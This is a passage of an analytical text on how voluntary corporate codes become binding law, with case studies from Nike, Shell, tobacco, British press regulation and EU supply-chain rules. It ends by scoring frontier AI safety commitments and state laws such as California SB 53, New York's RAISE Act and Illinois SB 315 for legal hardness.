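State laws against deception can let other people sue. The best-known case about a voluntary labor standard is *Kasky v. Nike*, which began in California in 1998. In 1993, Nike had signed a memorandum with its subcontractors taking responsibility for their compliance with local laws on wages, overtime, safety and the environment. From 1996, news reports alleged that factories in Asia were paying less than the minimum wage and exposing workers to abuse and toxic chemicals. Nike replied in press releases and letters to newspapers and universities that the factories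 obeyed local wage and safety laws and paid on average twice the minimum wage.

Marc Kasky, a California resident, sued Nike on behalf of the public, as state law then allowed anyone to do. According to the California Supreme Court's *Kasky v. Nike, Inc.* (2002), he had to show only that "members of the public are likely to be deceived". He could ask the court to order Nike to correct its statements and return money to customers, but only a public prosecutor could seek civil penalties.

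Nike argued that the suit violated its right to free speech. American courts strongly protect public debate but let governments ban false or misleading commercial speech, so the case depended on whether Nike's statements were public debate or commercial speech. Two lower courts considered them part of a public debate and dismissed the suit. In May 2002 the state supreme court reversed those rulings by four votes to three, according to *NIKE, INC., et al. v. MARC KASKY*, a case history from the free speech group FIRE. The majority held that the statements were commercial because Nike was addressing customers and making factual claims about its own operations to promote sales. Nike could still join debates on public issues and defend its labor practices, but its factual claims about those practices had to be true.

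At that stage the judges had to assume that Kasky's allegations were true, and no court decided whether they were. The US Supreme Court took the case but dismissed it in 2003 without ruling on the free speech question. Nike then settled by paying $1.5 million to the Fair Labor Association, a group that monitors factories.

The ruling created general law, but only about what companies say. California courts were still citing it in 2025, according to Syfert's *Kasky v. Nike, Inc., 45 P.3d 243 (Cal. 2003)*, a list of later decisions. The ruling gave no other shoe company a duty to monitor its suppliers, and Nike remained free to drop its own commitments if it stopped advertising them. In 2004, California voters limited such suits to people who had lost money or property.

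### How Dutch judges used soft law against Shell

A court can go further when the law contains a general duty of care, because judges have to decide what that duty requires. The Dutch civil code makes it unlawful to act against "what is generally accepted according to unwritten law". *The Power of Open Norms* (Kampourakis, 2021) examines how a court in The Hague used this clause against the oil and gas company Shell.

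The environmental group Milieudefensie began the case in 2018 with six other organizations. It relied on the rights to life and to private and family life. Human rights treaties bind governments, so it could not invoke those rights directly against a company. In May 2021 the district court held that they could still help define how a careful company behaves.

The judges then turned to the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, the soft law behind Germany's action plan. Under the principles, companies should respect human rights wherever they operate, whatever governments do, and this responsibility extends to their suppliers and customers. This mattered because about 85% of the emissions at issue came from Shell's supply chain and customers, mainly from people burning its fuel. The judges acknowledged that the principles were not legally binding, but used them as a guide because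 governments and companies had endorsed them so widely. They considered it irrelevant whether Shell itself had committed to the principles, though it had expressed support for them on its website.

The Guiding Principles contain no emissions target, so the court took one from climate science. It ordered Shell to cut its emissions by a net 45% from 2019 levels by the end of 2030. Shell had to achieve this cut in emissions from its own operations, but it only had to make a serious effort to cut those of its suppliers and customers. Macchi and van Zeben, two legal scholars, describe the judgment as the first to give a private company a specific duty to cut emissions beyond what existing regulation required.

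### What the appeal court kept and what it overturned

Shell appealed, arguing that only legislators can weigh the interests involved in moving away from fossil fuels. The Hague Court of Appeal (2024) rejected this argument because neither Dutch nor EU lawmakers had decided that companies need only obey existing climate laws. It again relied on the Guiding Principles, along with the OECD Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises, and held that companies like Shell have a duty to limit their emissions even where no regulation requires it.

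However, the court overturned the 45% order. It accepted that global emissions should fall by about that much, but that figure is an average across all industries and countries. If a factory switches from another company's coal to Shell's gas, for example, Shell's reported emissions rise while the world's may fall. The judges also looked for a figure specific to oil and gas, but the experts disagreed too much for them to settle on one. Even after Milieudefensie converted the experts' estimates to a common base year, the required cuts ranged from 28.5% to 51.7% for oil and from 30.1% to 50.5% for gas.

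Shell had already promised to halve the emissions from its own operations by 2030 compared with 2016, which both sides agreed was more than Milieudefensie was demanding. It had cut them by 31% by the end of 2023, so the court saw no sign that Shell was about to break its duty.

The two judgments hardened soft law in different ways. The district court's order was precise, but it bound only one company. The duty in the appeal judgment applies far more widely, and Lexxion's *Climate Litigation Brief #4/2024* (2024) interprets it as covering all companies. But the duty is too imprecise for a company to tell how much it has to cut its emissions. On the scale for firms' codes, the duty rates high on obligation and delegation and low on precision.

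Milieudefensie took the case to the Dutch Supreme Court, which heard it on 22 May 2026. Milieudefensie's lawyer, Roger Cox, argued that the appeal judges should not have used a broad test for whether a duty exists while demanding scientific consensus on its content, because these are "two sides of the same normative coin".

Milieudefensie (2026) published this account of the hearing. According to Insurance Journal (2026), the Supreme Court will consider only whether the appeal judges applied the law correctly and explained their findings adequately. In *Climate Change Regulation 2026*, Roessingh, Hinse and van der Rijt (2026) expected an independent adviser's opinion between October 2026 and March 2027, and a judgment between April and September 2027.

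### From one judgment to a general rule

The duty is already spreading through individual lawsuits. Milieudefensie sued the bank ING in March 2025, and Greenpeace sent a legal notice to the meat company JBS in April 2026. Milieudefensie filed a second suit against Shell that spring, after the appeal judges remarked that investing in new oil and gas fields might conflict with the duty of care. Milieudefensie wants to stop Shell from producing from fields that Shell decided to develop after the start of 2022. Roessingh and colleagues point out that Milieudefensie's argument for bringing the case in Amsterdam would let campaigners sue any company in the world in Dutch courts over its contribution to climate change.

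There is less evidence that such suits lead to statutes. A Dutch legal article, *Urgenda Milieudefensie Shell and beyond* (2024), quotes a 2022 finding by the UN's climate science panel that it was still unclear how far climate cases result in new rules. The 2021 judgment against Shell probably didn't cause the many climate laws the EU adopted after it, including a 2024 directive on companies' climate plans. Those laws came from the European Green Deal, which the European Commission had announced in 2019. None of them set a percentage emissions cut for individual companies, the most distinctive part of the 2021 order.

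On 25 June 2026, a Paris court ruled that TotalEnergies must account for the emissions from burning the oil and gas it sells. In *Courts Are Doing Their Part on Climate. But Is Anyone Else?*, Sarliève (2026) asks whether legislators will act too.

### Tobacco companies ask Congress for a law

Lawsuits can also make a statute attractive to the companies being sued. Suppose a company worth 500 faces a 10% chance of a court award of 1,000. Its expected loss is 100, but losing the case would bankrupt it, so it may prefer a law that rules out the award but is certain to cost it 120.

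American tobacco companies tried to make this kind of bargain in 1997, when about 40 states were suing them over the cost of treating sick smokers. In June, the companies and state attorneys general agreed on a plan to put to Congress. The companies would pay $368.5 billion over 25 years, accept regulation by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and give up much of their advertising. In return, they wanted Congress to ban class actions and punitive damages over their past conduct and cap their annual payments in other cases. They needed a statute because the attorneys general could not waive other people's right to sue.

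Senators raised the amount the companies would pay to more than $500 billion and weakened their protection from lawsuits. The companies withdrew their support in April 1998 and campaigned against the bill, which failed in the Senate that June. In November, 46 states and the four largest companies agreed to a settlement of about $206 billion over 25 years, with narrower advertising limits. Because these limits were contractual, they bound only the companies that signed. States then passed laws requiring other cigarette makers to pay into escrow accounts, partly to keep them from undercutting the companies that had settled.

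Congress did not give the FDA authority over tobacco until 2009. Philip Morris, the largest tobacco company, supported that law even though it gave the industry no immunity from lawsuits. The litigation of the 1990s produced a draft of federal regulation and a binding contract, but not the federal statute the companies had requested.

Makers of small aircraft were more successful. They blamed lawsuits over old planes for a collapse in production and asked Congress for a time limit on such claims. Cessna, which had stopped making piston-engined planes in 1986, promised to start again if Congress agreed. The General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 barred most suits over accidents involving planes and parts more than 18 years old, and Cessna resumed production. The act added no safety duties. Fear of liability can therefore lead to a statute without making any voluntary code binding, if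 legislators grant protection from lawsuits and don't require safety measures in exchange.

Shell argued in its defense in court that climate duties belong to legislators. It was not asking for a bargain like this. In 2020, while the suit was pending, it did urge the EU to set clear and binding targets, but it presented them as a way to speed up the energy transition.

### Do lawsuits make companies promise less?

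Companies may promise less if they can be held liable for their promises. Critics of the Nike ruling made a version of this argument. FindLaw's *California's "Creeping Commercial Speech"* calls the decision an attack on business participation in public debates and objects that a plaintiff who had suffered no harm could suppress a company's defense of its labor practices.

Nike's behavior partly supports the critics. It stopped publishing its corporate responsibility report after the 2002 ruling and resumed in 2005, after the settlement. The 2005 report named more than 700 factories that made its products, far more than Nike had disclosed before. The lawsuit seems to have stopped Nike's reporting for a few years, but one company's reaction is weak evidence about other companies.

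Shell has also hedged its promises. In an April 2020 briefing for investors, it announced an ambition to reach net-zero emissions by 2050, but warned that its operating plans and budgets did not yet reflect it. The climate suit may have encouraged this caution, but companies also add such warnings to protect themselves from investors. Roessingh and colleagues report that companies in the Netherlands and elsewhere are reassessing their voluntary climate targets, and attribute this to changing regulation and uncertainty about how fast the economy will move away from fossil fuels. In their account, the retreat has led campaigners to sue, rather than the other way round.

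Making no public commitments protects a company against a claim of deception, but protects it less where judges apply a general duty of care. The court in the 2021 Shell case would have used the Guiding Principles against the company even if it had never endorsed them. On appeal, Shell's target for emissions from its own operations helped its case, because the target was specific and the company was on course to meet it. But the judges cited its targets for customers' emissions against it, as proof that Shell had some influence over what customers burn. A cautious lawyer might therefore tell a company to retain the commitments it is sure of meeting and drop those that depend on other people.

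## Why some voluntary codes stay voluntary, and some statutes are weakened

A voluntary code may stay voluntary even after a scandal, a missed target or a costly lawsuit has persuaded most legislators that it needs legal force, because one unwilling chamber, party or minister may be enough to stop a bill. Political scientists call the stages of law-making at which this can happen veto points.

### How one more chamber can block a bill

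The standard theory of blocked legislation comes from the political scientist George Tsebelis. His *Decision Making in Political Systems* (1995) defines a veto player as a person or group that must agree before policy can change. Constitutions create some veto players, such as the American president, House and Senate. Others are parties in a coalition government, which can refuse to support a partner's bill. A chamber that can only delay bills does not count, so Tsebelis treats Britain as having a single chamber. He also ignores a chamber with the same political make-up as another veto player, because it would not block anything the other accepts.

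Suppose we score safety rules from 0 (no demands) to 10 (very strict), and an industry's voluntary code scores 2. Each veto player has a preferred score and accepts any bill whose score is closer to it than the code's. The lower chamber proposes a bill that scores 6.

| Veto player | Preferred score | Bills it prefers to the code | Accepts the bill? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower chamber | 8 | Anything above 2 | Yes |
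| President | 5 | Between 2 and 8 | Yes |
| Upper chamber | 3 | Between 2 and 4 | No |

The bill would become law if there were no upper chamber, but with one, only a bill that scores less than 4 can pass. If the upper chamber preferred a score of 2 or lower, no law stricter than the code could pass. If it preferred 7, it would accept the bill, and adding the chamber would make no difference. The number of veto players therefore matters less than how far apart their preferences are.

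Tsebelis adds that a divided group is easier to win over than a united one, because more versions of a bill can get a majority within it.

The theory identifies where change is difficult, but does not predict that change will happen wherever it is easy. A single-party British government could have passed a general law on sugar in food after the voluntary programme failed, but chose not to. In *Veto Players*, Tsebelis (2002) also expects judges and officials to act more independently where legislators struggle to change the law. If he is right, some codes that cannot become statutes will gain legal force through courts and agencies.

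### Why blocked legislation also weakens the code

Veto players affect which voluntary codes a firm will accept, because the firm compares the cost of a code with the probability and cost of the law it expects otherwise. Suppose a law would cost a firm 100, and the lower chamber and the president each have an 80% chance of approving it. If their decisions are independent, the law has a 64% chance of passing, and the firm will accept a code costing up to 64. If an upper chamber must also approve the law, and has an independent 25% chance of doing so, the law's chance of passing falls to 16%, and the firm will accept a code costing up to 16.

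The upper chamber may also insist on a milder law. If the strictest bill it will pass would cost the firm 30, the firm has no reason to accept a code that costs more, even if the bill is certain to pass.

We should therefore expect codes to demand less and last longer where many veto players have different aims. The agreements between European employers and unions fit this prediction, since employers stopped accepting strict commitments after the EU admitted more governments that opposed social regulation.

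### American and European codes for digital markets

Governments also differ in the kind of pressure they put on firms. Newman and Bach (2004), in *Self-Regulatory Trajectories in the Shadow of Public Power*, compared how American and European companies regulated themselves on online content and data privacy. They attribute the differences to the tools public authorities used to get firms to act together, and call the American approach "legalistic" and the European one "coordinated".

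According to Bach (2007), American officials leave rule-writing to firms but may legislate if the firms fail, and the risk of expensive lawsuits keeps companies careful in the meantime. European governments help firms form associations, discuss policy goals with them, and can make the resulting rules enforceable in court. Bach traces the European approach to the medieval guilds.

A 1995 EU directive on privacy imposed legal duties and encouraged trade associations to write codes explaining how to meet them. In the United States, websites that dealt with adults were mostly bound only by their own promises. Legislative deadlock therefore weakens an American privacy code more than a European one, which is already backed by legislation.

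Two policy areas are a narrow basis for a general claim about two continents. European officials also sometimes lose control of the codes they help to create. In the plastics and paper industries, their influence faded once the agreements had prevented legislation.

### Organized opposition, expertise and quiet politics

Tsebelis accepts that a powerful interest group can act as a veto player in its own field, even though no constitution mentions it. Small industries have an advantage here. Suppose a rule would cost five firms 20 million each and be worth 4 to each of 50 million people. The total benefit, 200 million, is twice the total cost. But each firm has reason to spend millions fighting the rule, while few people would give up an afternoon to gain 4.

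Firms also have knowledge that officials need. The political scientist Pepper Culpepper studied this advantage in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), a book about the rules on who controls large companies. Understanding Society's *Quiet politics* (2011) quotes his view that managers rely on strong lobbying and on legislators and reporters deferring to managers' expertise. Culpepper argues that political parties have little reason to develop their own expertise on subjects voters ignore. *Quiet Politics and the power of business*, an introduction to later research, quotes his summary that "business power goes down as political salience goes up". Salience here means how much an issue matters to the average voter compared with other issues.

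An essay in American Affairs describes evidence that fits this argument. Mark Smith examined more than 2,000 issues on which the US Chamber of Commerce, one of the country's biggest lobbying spenders, had taken a position, and found that it tended to lose unless public opinion was on its side. According to the essay, this is because businesses usually unite over prominent issues, on which politicians have to consider voters. A code for the energy use of set-top boxes has a better chance of staying voluntary, because few voters have an opinion on it and officials struggle to keep up with the technology.

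Some codes also stay voluntary because they work reasonably well. In 2000, the FTC sent unaccompanied teenagers to buy video games that the industry had rated for people aged 17 and over, and 85% succeeded. By 2013, only 13% did. Constitutional law also helped keep this code voluntary. In 2011, the US Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent games to children because it violated free speech.

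### British newspapers after the phone-hacking scandal

Quiet politics cannot explain why British newspapers escaped binding regulation, at least at first. In 2011 the country learned that journalists at the *News of the World* had hacked the phones of celebrities and a murdered schoolgirl. The paper closed, and Prime Minister David Cameron ordered an inquiry led by a senior judge, Lord Justice Leveson. In November 2012 Leveson recommended that newspapers set up a regulator independent of editors and politicians, and that a separate body check whether the regulator met defined standards.

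The main parties agreed on a royal charter, a formal document that the monarch issues on ministers' advice, instead of a press statute. The 2013 charter created a panel to approve press regulators. Newspapers could still choose whether to join one, but Parliament gave them a strong incentive to do so in section 40 of the Crime and Courts Act 2013.

If a politician sued a newspaper for libel and lost, after each side had spent £100,000 on lawyers, the politician would normally have to pay most of the newspaper's costs. Under section 40, a newspaper that had not joined an approved regulator would usually have had to pay both sides' costs, or £200,000, even though it had won. Section 40 would have raised obligation from low to medium on the scale for firms' codes, because membership would have been optional but had legal consequences.

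Section 40 could take effect only if a minister signed an order, and no minister ever did. Most large publishers set up their own regulator, IPSO, which never applied for approval. The panel approved a smaller regulator, Impress, in 2016. According to MediaWrites, publishers were reluctant to join partly because they thought Impress was biased. Impress's chief executive had posted tweets that critics considered partisan, and a trust linked to Max Mosley, a critic of the press, guaranteed its funding.

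On 1 March 2018 the government announced that it would seek to repeal section 40. It also cancelled the second part of the inquiry, which, as Antoniou explains, was to examine unlawful conduct inside media companies and journalists' relations with the police. Press Gazette's *Government closes Leveson Inquiry and pledges to repeal Section 40 laws* reports that 79% of direct respondents to a public consultation wanted full repeal and 7% wanted section 40 brought fully into force. People choose whether to answer a consultation, so these figures are a poor measure of public opinion. Parliament repealed section 40 in the Media Act 2024. The Act became law on the day the parliamentary session ended, according to a decision by the ICO, the UK's information regulator.

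Opposition to the penalties also came from outside the newspaper industry. The Committee to Protect Journalists and nine other organizations, including campaign groups, called for repeal because publishers might have to pay people who had sued them and lost (CPJ, 2024). In an industry lobbying paper, *Media Bill Report Stage Third Reading Briefing Repeal of Section 40* (2024), the News Media Association also complained that Parliament had never properly examined the clause.

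Supporters of section 40 suspected a bargain between ministers and newspaper owners, and Press Gazette's *Media Bill passed* records some peers' objections. Supporters also doubted the claim that the penalties could ruin publishers. Inforrm (2024), a media law blog, describes a long freedom of information dispute over the evidence for that claim. The government released an internal email about its financial analysis only in November 2024, six months after the repeal.

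Britain has few veto players, and Parliament legislated within months of Leveson's report. But the act let each later minister block section 40 by doing nothing. Newspapers only had to wait for public anger to fade, and they had more influence than most industries over what the public read about the dispute.

### The EU's pledge on women on company boards

An EU law on women's share of board seats met an obstacle before it passed. In March 2011 Viviane Reding, then the EU's justice commissioner, asked listed companies to pledge that women would hold 30% of their board seats by 2015 and 40% by 2020. Only 24 companies signed in the first year. In November 2012 the European Commission proposed a directive that would set a 40% target for women among non-executive directors, who supervise a company's managers.

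Both the European Parliament and the Council had to approve the directive. Parliament adopted its position in 2013, but the Council blocked the proposal until March 2022, according to the European Parliament's *Parliament approves landmark rules to boost gender equality on corporate boards*. IEU Monitoring reports that some governments did not think binding EU rules were the best way to pursue the goal. Members of the European Parliament announced the final deal in June 2022 (Hetzner 2022).

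The deadlock ended mainly because Germany's government changed. In Social Europe's *Ten years for a small but important step for women* (2022), one of Parliament's lead negotiators blames the long delay mainly on German conservatives and liberals. In December 2021 a coalition of Social Democrats, Greens and liberals replaced the conservative-led government. Supporters of the directive then tried again, working with France, which chaired the Council's meetings in the first half of 2022.

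The directive would have narrowly failed if Germany had abstained. A directive of this kind needs the support of 55% of member states with 65% of the EU's population, and an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. At the Council's vote in October 2022, Poland, Hungary and Sweden were opposed and the Czech Republic, Estonia, Latvia and Slovakia abstained, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council adopted its position on ‘Women on Boards’ Directive*. Those seven countries had about 17% of the EU's population and Germany had nearly 19%, so without Germany the supporters would have had just under 65%.

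Germany's shift probably had other causes besides the change of coalition. Germany already had a quota for its largest companies, and the directive let countries keep effective measures of their own, so it would require little of German companies. An earlier Agence Europe report quotes the EU's equality commissioner as saying that the Netherlands and Ireland had also become more willing to negotiate.

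The pledge's failure gave the Commission a reason to propose a law in 2012, but governments could ignore that failure for ten years. In the meantime, several countries introduced their own quotas. By the time of the deal, women held 30.6% of board seats in the EU's largest listed companies. The European Parliament's *Women on boards* gives national figures from 45.3% in France, which had a binding quota, down to 8.5%.

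### How the EU and Germany cut back supply chain law

Veto players can block attempts to weaken a statute, just as they can block attempts to make a voluntary code binding, because both require their agreement. But a statute can still be weakened if they all change their minds. The EU's 2024 directive on supply chains required companies with more than 1,000 employees and €450 million in turnover to look for and address harm to people and the environment in their supply chains. In February 2025, before any company had to comply, the Commission proposed cutting it back.

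By then, elections had moved the European Parliament to the right. Hofmann reports in *EU supply chain law to be relaxed* that Parliament voted for a much weaker version in November 2025. The final changes, which the EU published in February 2026, limit the directive to companies with more than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in turnover. *Corporate Environmental and Climate Due Diligence and Reporting in the EU* (Van den Berghe, Riccardi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the changes also remove the duty to adopt a climate plan.

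*By invitation only* (Kergueno, Schmoland and colleagues, 2026), a report for the campaign group Transparency International EU, blames the cuts on closed consultations in which large companies and American-linked interests had too much say. Its records of meetings are good evidence of who had access to lawmakers but weaker evidence that this access caused the cuts, because many governments already wanted to reduce companies' costs while growth was slow.

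The directive was also an easy target because it did not yet apply. Most companies had not yet spent money on complying, so they had less reason to want their competitors to comply too. Section 40 had a similar weakness. Halfteck proposes that legislators pass laws with a delayed start, but opponents can use the delay to get the law cancelled.

A written coalition promise helped produce Germany's supply chain act of 2021, but in 2025 the conservatives and the Social Democrats agreed to abolish the act when Germany adopted the EU directive into national law, and to remove its reporting duty sooner (KPMG Law, *Supply Chain Act*, 2025). That September the cabinet approved a bill to end the annual reports and narrow the penalties. The duty to look for and address harm would remain, according to *Changes to the German Supply Chain Act*, a summary by the chambers of commerce (DIHK).

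In July 2026 the coalition went further and decided to adopt the EU's reduced rules without adding to them. *Reformpaket der Koalition* (van Rinsum, 2026) puts the number of companies that would still have binding duties at about 150, down from the several thousand that the German act has covered since 2024. Obligation would stay high for those companies but drop to low for nearly all the others. The EU directive has a clause meant to stop countries from using it to weaken existing laws, which could give opponents of the cuts grounds for a legal challenge.

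Business groups want further cuts to Germany's supply chain act. *Abschaffung des Lieferkettensorgfaltspflichten-Änderungsgesetz* (2026), a Bavarian association's entry in the Lobbyregister, Germany's public record of lobbying, calls for complete abolition. iwd's *Vereinfachtes Lieferkettengesetz geht in die richtige Richtung*, from a business-funded research institute, argues that such laws drive companies out of poor countries, and notes that German imports of goods from developing countries fell by 22% in 2023, the act's first year. But comparing two years cannot separate the act's effect from changes in prices and demand.

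A government can also weaken a law without changing its text. In August 2026, ZDFheute's *Lieferkettengesetz unter Druck* reported that the economics ministry was systematically weakening checks by the agency that enforces the act. Delegation is still formally high, because the agency can investigate and fine companies, but those powers have little effect if the ministry discourages their use.

The Bundestag's petitions committee has confirmed that the German act stays in force until the new rules replace it. *Lieferkettengesetz* (Koch, 2026) reports that the government was still working on the cuts in December 2026. Germanwatch, Misereor and Oxfam were asking the government to strengthen the act instead, by making it easier for workers abroad to sue for damages in German courts.

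## Frontier AI codes and laws from 2023 to 2026, measured for hardness

Since 2023, governments have used voluntary codes and statutes to influence the developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. Many of these instruments rely on safety frameworks, documents in which developers state which severe risks they test for and what they will do when a model reaches a set level of danger. A company might state that it will add safeguards before releasing a model that could help an untrained person make a biological weapon.

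The table scores nine instruments on obligation, precision and delegation, using the coding rule for firms. The scores apply to each instrument's central duty, since minor provisions can differ. The scores for the New York and Illinois laws reflect how they will stand once their main duties apply.

| Instrument | Central duty | Status in December 2026 | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
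| White House commitments (July 2023) | Test models and share information about risks | Voluntary | Low | Low | Low |
| Seoul commitments (May 2024) | Publish a safety framework | Voluntary | Low | Medium | Low |
| EU AI Act, duties for the most capable models (2024) | Evaluate models and reduce serious risks | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 | High | Low | High |
| EU Code of Practice, safety chapter (July 2025) | Follow detailed steps for meeting the Act's duties | Optional, with legal effect through the Act | Medium | Medium | High |
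| California SB 53 (September 2025) | Publish and follow a safety framework | In force since January 2026 | High | Medium | High |
| New York RAISE Act (December 2025, amended March 2026) | Publish and follow a safety framework | Takes effect in January 2027 | High | Medium | High |
| Illinois SB 315 (July 2026) | Publish and follow a safety framework, with yearly outside audits | Framework and audit duties start in January 2028 | High | Medium | High |
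| US testing framework (order of June 2026) | Give the government early access to models | Voluntary | Low | Low | Medium |
| Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities (September 2026) | Set up internal controls, outside audits and board oversight | Voluntary | Low | Medium | Medium |

### Promises to governments in 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 seven companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies joined in September. The companies promised to have their own staff and outside experts test new models before release, and to share information about risks with governments and one another. They also promised to protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that determine how a trained model behaves.

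Obligation was low because the companies could abandon these commitments without breaking any law, as long as they did not mislead the public about it. Precision was low because most of the commitments called for investment, research or sharing without saying how much was enough. One company could hire two outside testers for a week, another could hire fifty for three months, and both could claim to have complied. Delegation was low because no outside body had authority to check compliance. The companies expected law to follow, since they intended to keep the commitments until regulations covered substantially the same issues.

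At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies from North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and the number later rose to 20. Each company promised to publish a safety framework with thresholds for intolerable risk before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each also promised not to develop or deploy any model whose risks it could not keep below those thresholds.

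These commitments were also low on obligation but medium on precision. Anyone could check whether a company had published a framework by the deadline, but each company chose its own thresholds. Delegation was low because the companies judged their own compliance. Private groups have tried to assess compliance themselves, but the companies never agreed to accept their grades. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by a Washington think tank, cites a tracker that gave Anthropic a B– for keeping the Seoul commitments and other leading developers a C or worse.

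### A European statute with a voluntary code attached

In the EU the statute came first, and the voluntary code explains how to comply with it. The AI Act of 2024 gives developers of the most capable general-purpose models four extra duties: they must evaluate their models, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. These duties cover models trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations, and the European Commission's AI Office can designate smaller models that pose similar risks.

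CSIS points out that the Act words these duties broadly and gives no details about how to meet them, so it scores low on precision. It scores high on obligation, and also on delegation, because the Commission can investigate and fine companies and EU courts can review its decisions. Abbott and colleagues gave Europe's original competition rules the same combination of scores in their table.

The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, supplies the missing detail. Developers can sign it and rely on it to show that they comply with the Act. Those that don't sign must show compliance another way, so obligation is medium. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

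Some of the code is exact. A developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. But the code also requires outside evaluation of a model unless the model is similar to one already considered safe enough, or the developer cannot find suitable experts. Two observers could easily disagree about whether either exception applies, so precision is medium. Delegation is high because the AI Office, not the developer, judges whether following the code has satisfied the Act.

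The Act's duties for these developers began to apply on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

The EU's disinformation code came before the statute, unlike the frontier AI code. But companies' voluntary practice seems to have influenced the details of the frontier AI code too. An Oxford report that CSIS cites compared several companies' published frameworks with the code's safety measures and found a great deal of alignment.

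### California enforces the companies' own frameworks

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. It was the first state statute specifically about frontier AI safety, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the National Law Review's *California Enacts SB 53* (2025).

The act's main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) requires them to write, publish and follow a framework that covers ten subjects, including how they define dangerous capabilities, protect model weights and manage risks from using models internally.

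Companies must also publish a report with each new model and must normally send state officials a summary of internal risks every three months. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The act protects employees who work on these risks if they report a serious danger.

Obligation is high because the state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a company's failure to follow its own framework. Precision is medium because a court could easily tell whether a company had published a framework, but might struggle to tell whether the company had followed it if the wording was vague. For example, a promise to "consider appropriate safeguards" would be almost impossible to break. Delegation is high because courts decide disputes, though only the attorney general can sue for these penalties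 and no state agency has general power to write more detailed safety rules.

### New York gives up a ban on dangerous releases

New York's legislature passed a more demanding bill in June 2025. According to *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, a summary by the law firm Hunton, the bill's central rule would have barred large developers from deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. A court could therefore have ruled that a release was too dangerous even if the company's own policy allowed it.

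Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would change it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her objection that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amendment she signed on 27 March 2026 replaced the original ban with a framework duty very close to California's. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, it also cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones.

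The amended act is more precise than the original but requires less of developers. They now decide how much risk is acceptable, and the state checks whether they have followed their own documents and reported honestly.

New York still goes further than California in a few ways. The amendment, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, requires a framework to describe the developer's approach "in detail". It also requires a developer to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of concluding that one has occurred or learning enough to reasonably believe so. A company therefore cannot delay the deadline by taking weeks to reach a formal conclusion.

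The act also creates an office in the state's financial services department, funded by the large developers. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, notes that this office can issue regulations, which may include further reporting and publication requirements. New York's delegation is thus stronger than California's, although both score high. Obligation is also high because the attorney general can seek the new fines. Precision remains medium because developers still choose what to promise in their frameworks. The amended act has no whistleblower protections and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

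### Illinois adds outside audits

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. It was the third state AI safety law and the first to require an annual independent audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Legislators in other states had tried and failed to require outside checks. CSIS records that California legislators added to SB 53 a duty to hire an outside evaluator in July 2025 and then removed it, and that New York legislators dropped a similar duty after fierce opposition.

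Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* reports that auditors must have expertise in frontier model safety and no financial conflicts of interest. They assess the company's internal controls and whether it has substantially complied with the act. The company must then publish a summary and a redacted report, and send both to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency.

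Illinois scores high on obligation because the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $3 million per violation, according to the Daily Herald. Delegation is also high because the attorney general can sue a company, and auditors will give officials evidence that does not come only from the company. Precision is medium, as in the other two states. An auditor can check whether a developer ran the tests it promised, but the act does not specify what test result would make a model too dangerous to release.

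The audits are also delayed. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) states that whistleblower protections and a duty to file basic information with the state start on 1 January 2027, and that the framework and audit duties start a year later. Similar delays in other laws, such as the EU's supply chain directive, gave opponents time to weaken them.

### Obligation rose more than precision

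State legislators left little doubt that they were hardening an existing practice. One of SB 53's findings is that major developers had "already voluntarily established" safety frameworks as an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough. New York's amendment contains almost the same finding. The recitals in the EU's car emissions regulation are similar evidence of hardening, because they cited the carmakers' voluntary commitments.

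The Seoul commitments and SB 53 both call for companies to publish frameworks with thresholds they choose themselves, so precision is medium in both. Obligation and delegation rose from low in the Seoul commitments to high in SB 53. Precision did increase for some secondary duties, such as incident reporting, which now has exact deadlines.

In one respect, the state laws require less than the companies promised in Seoul. The signatories said they would not develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not keep below their thresholds. SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it sets thresholds, reduces risks and reviews its safeguards before release, but it does not require a promise to hold any model back. California can enforce such a promise only if the developer includes it in its framework.

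For companies that had already published frameworks, the main new burdens are reporting incidents and internal risks and, in Illinois, hiring auditors. The laws passed partly because they added little to what these companies already did. CSIS found that the most demanding state proposals, such as California's vetoed SB 1047, failed, while modest bills that mirrored industry practice succeeded.

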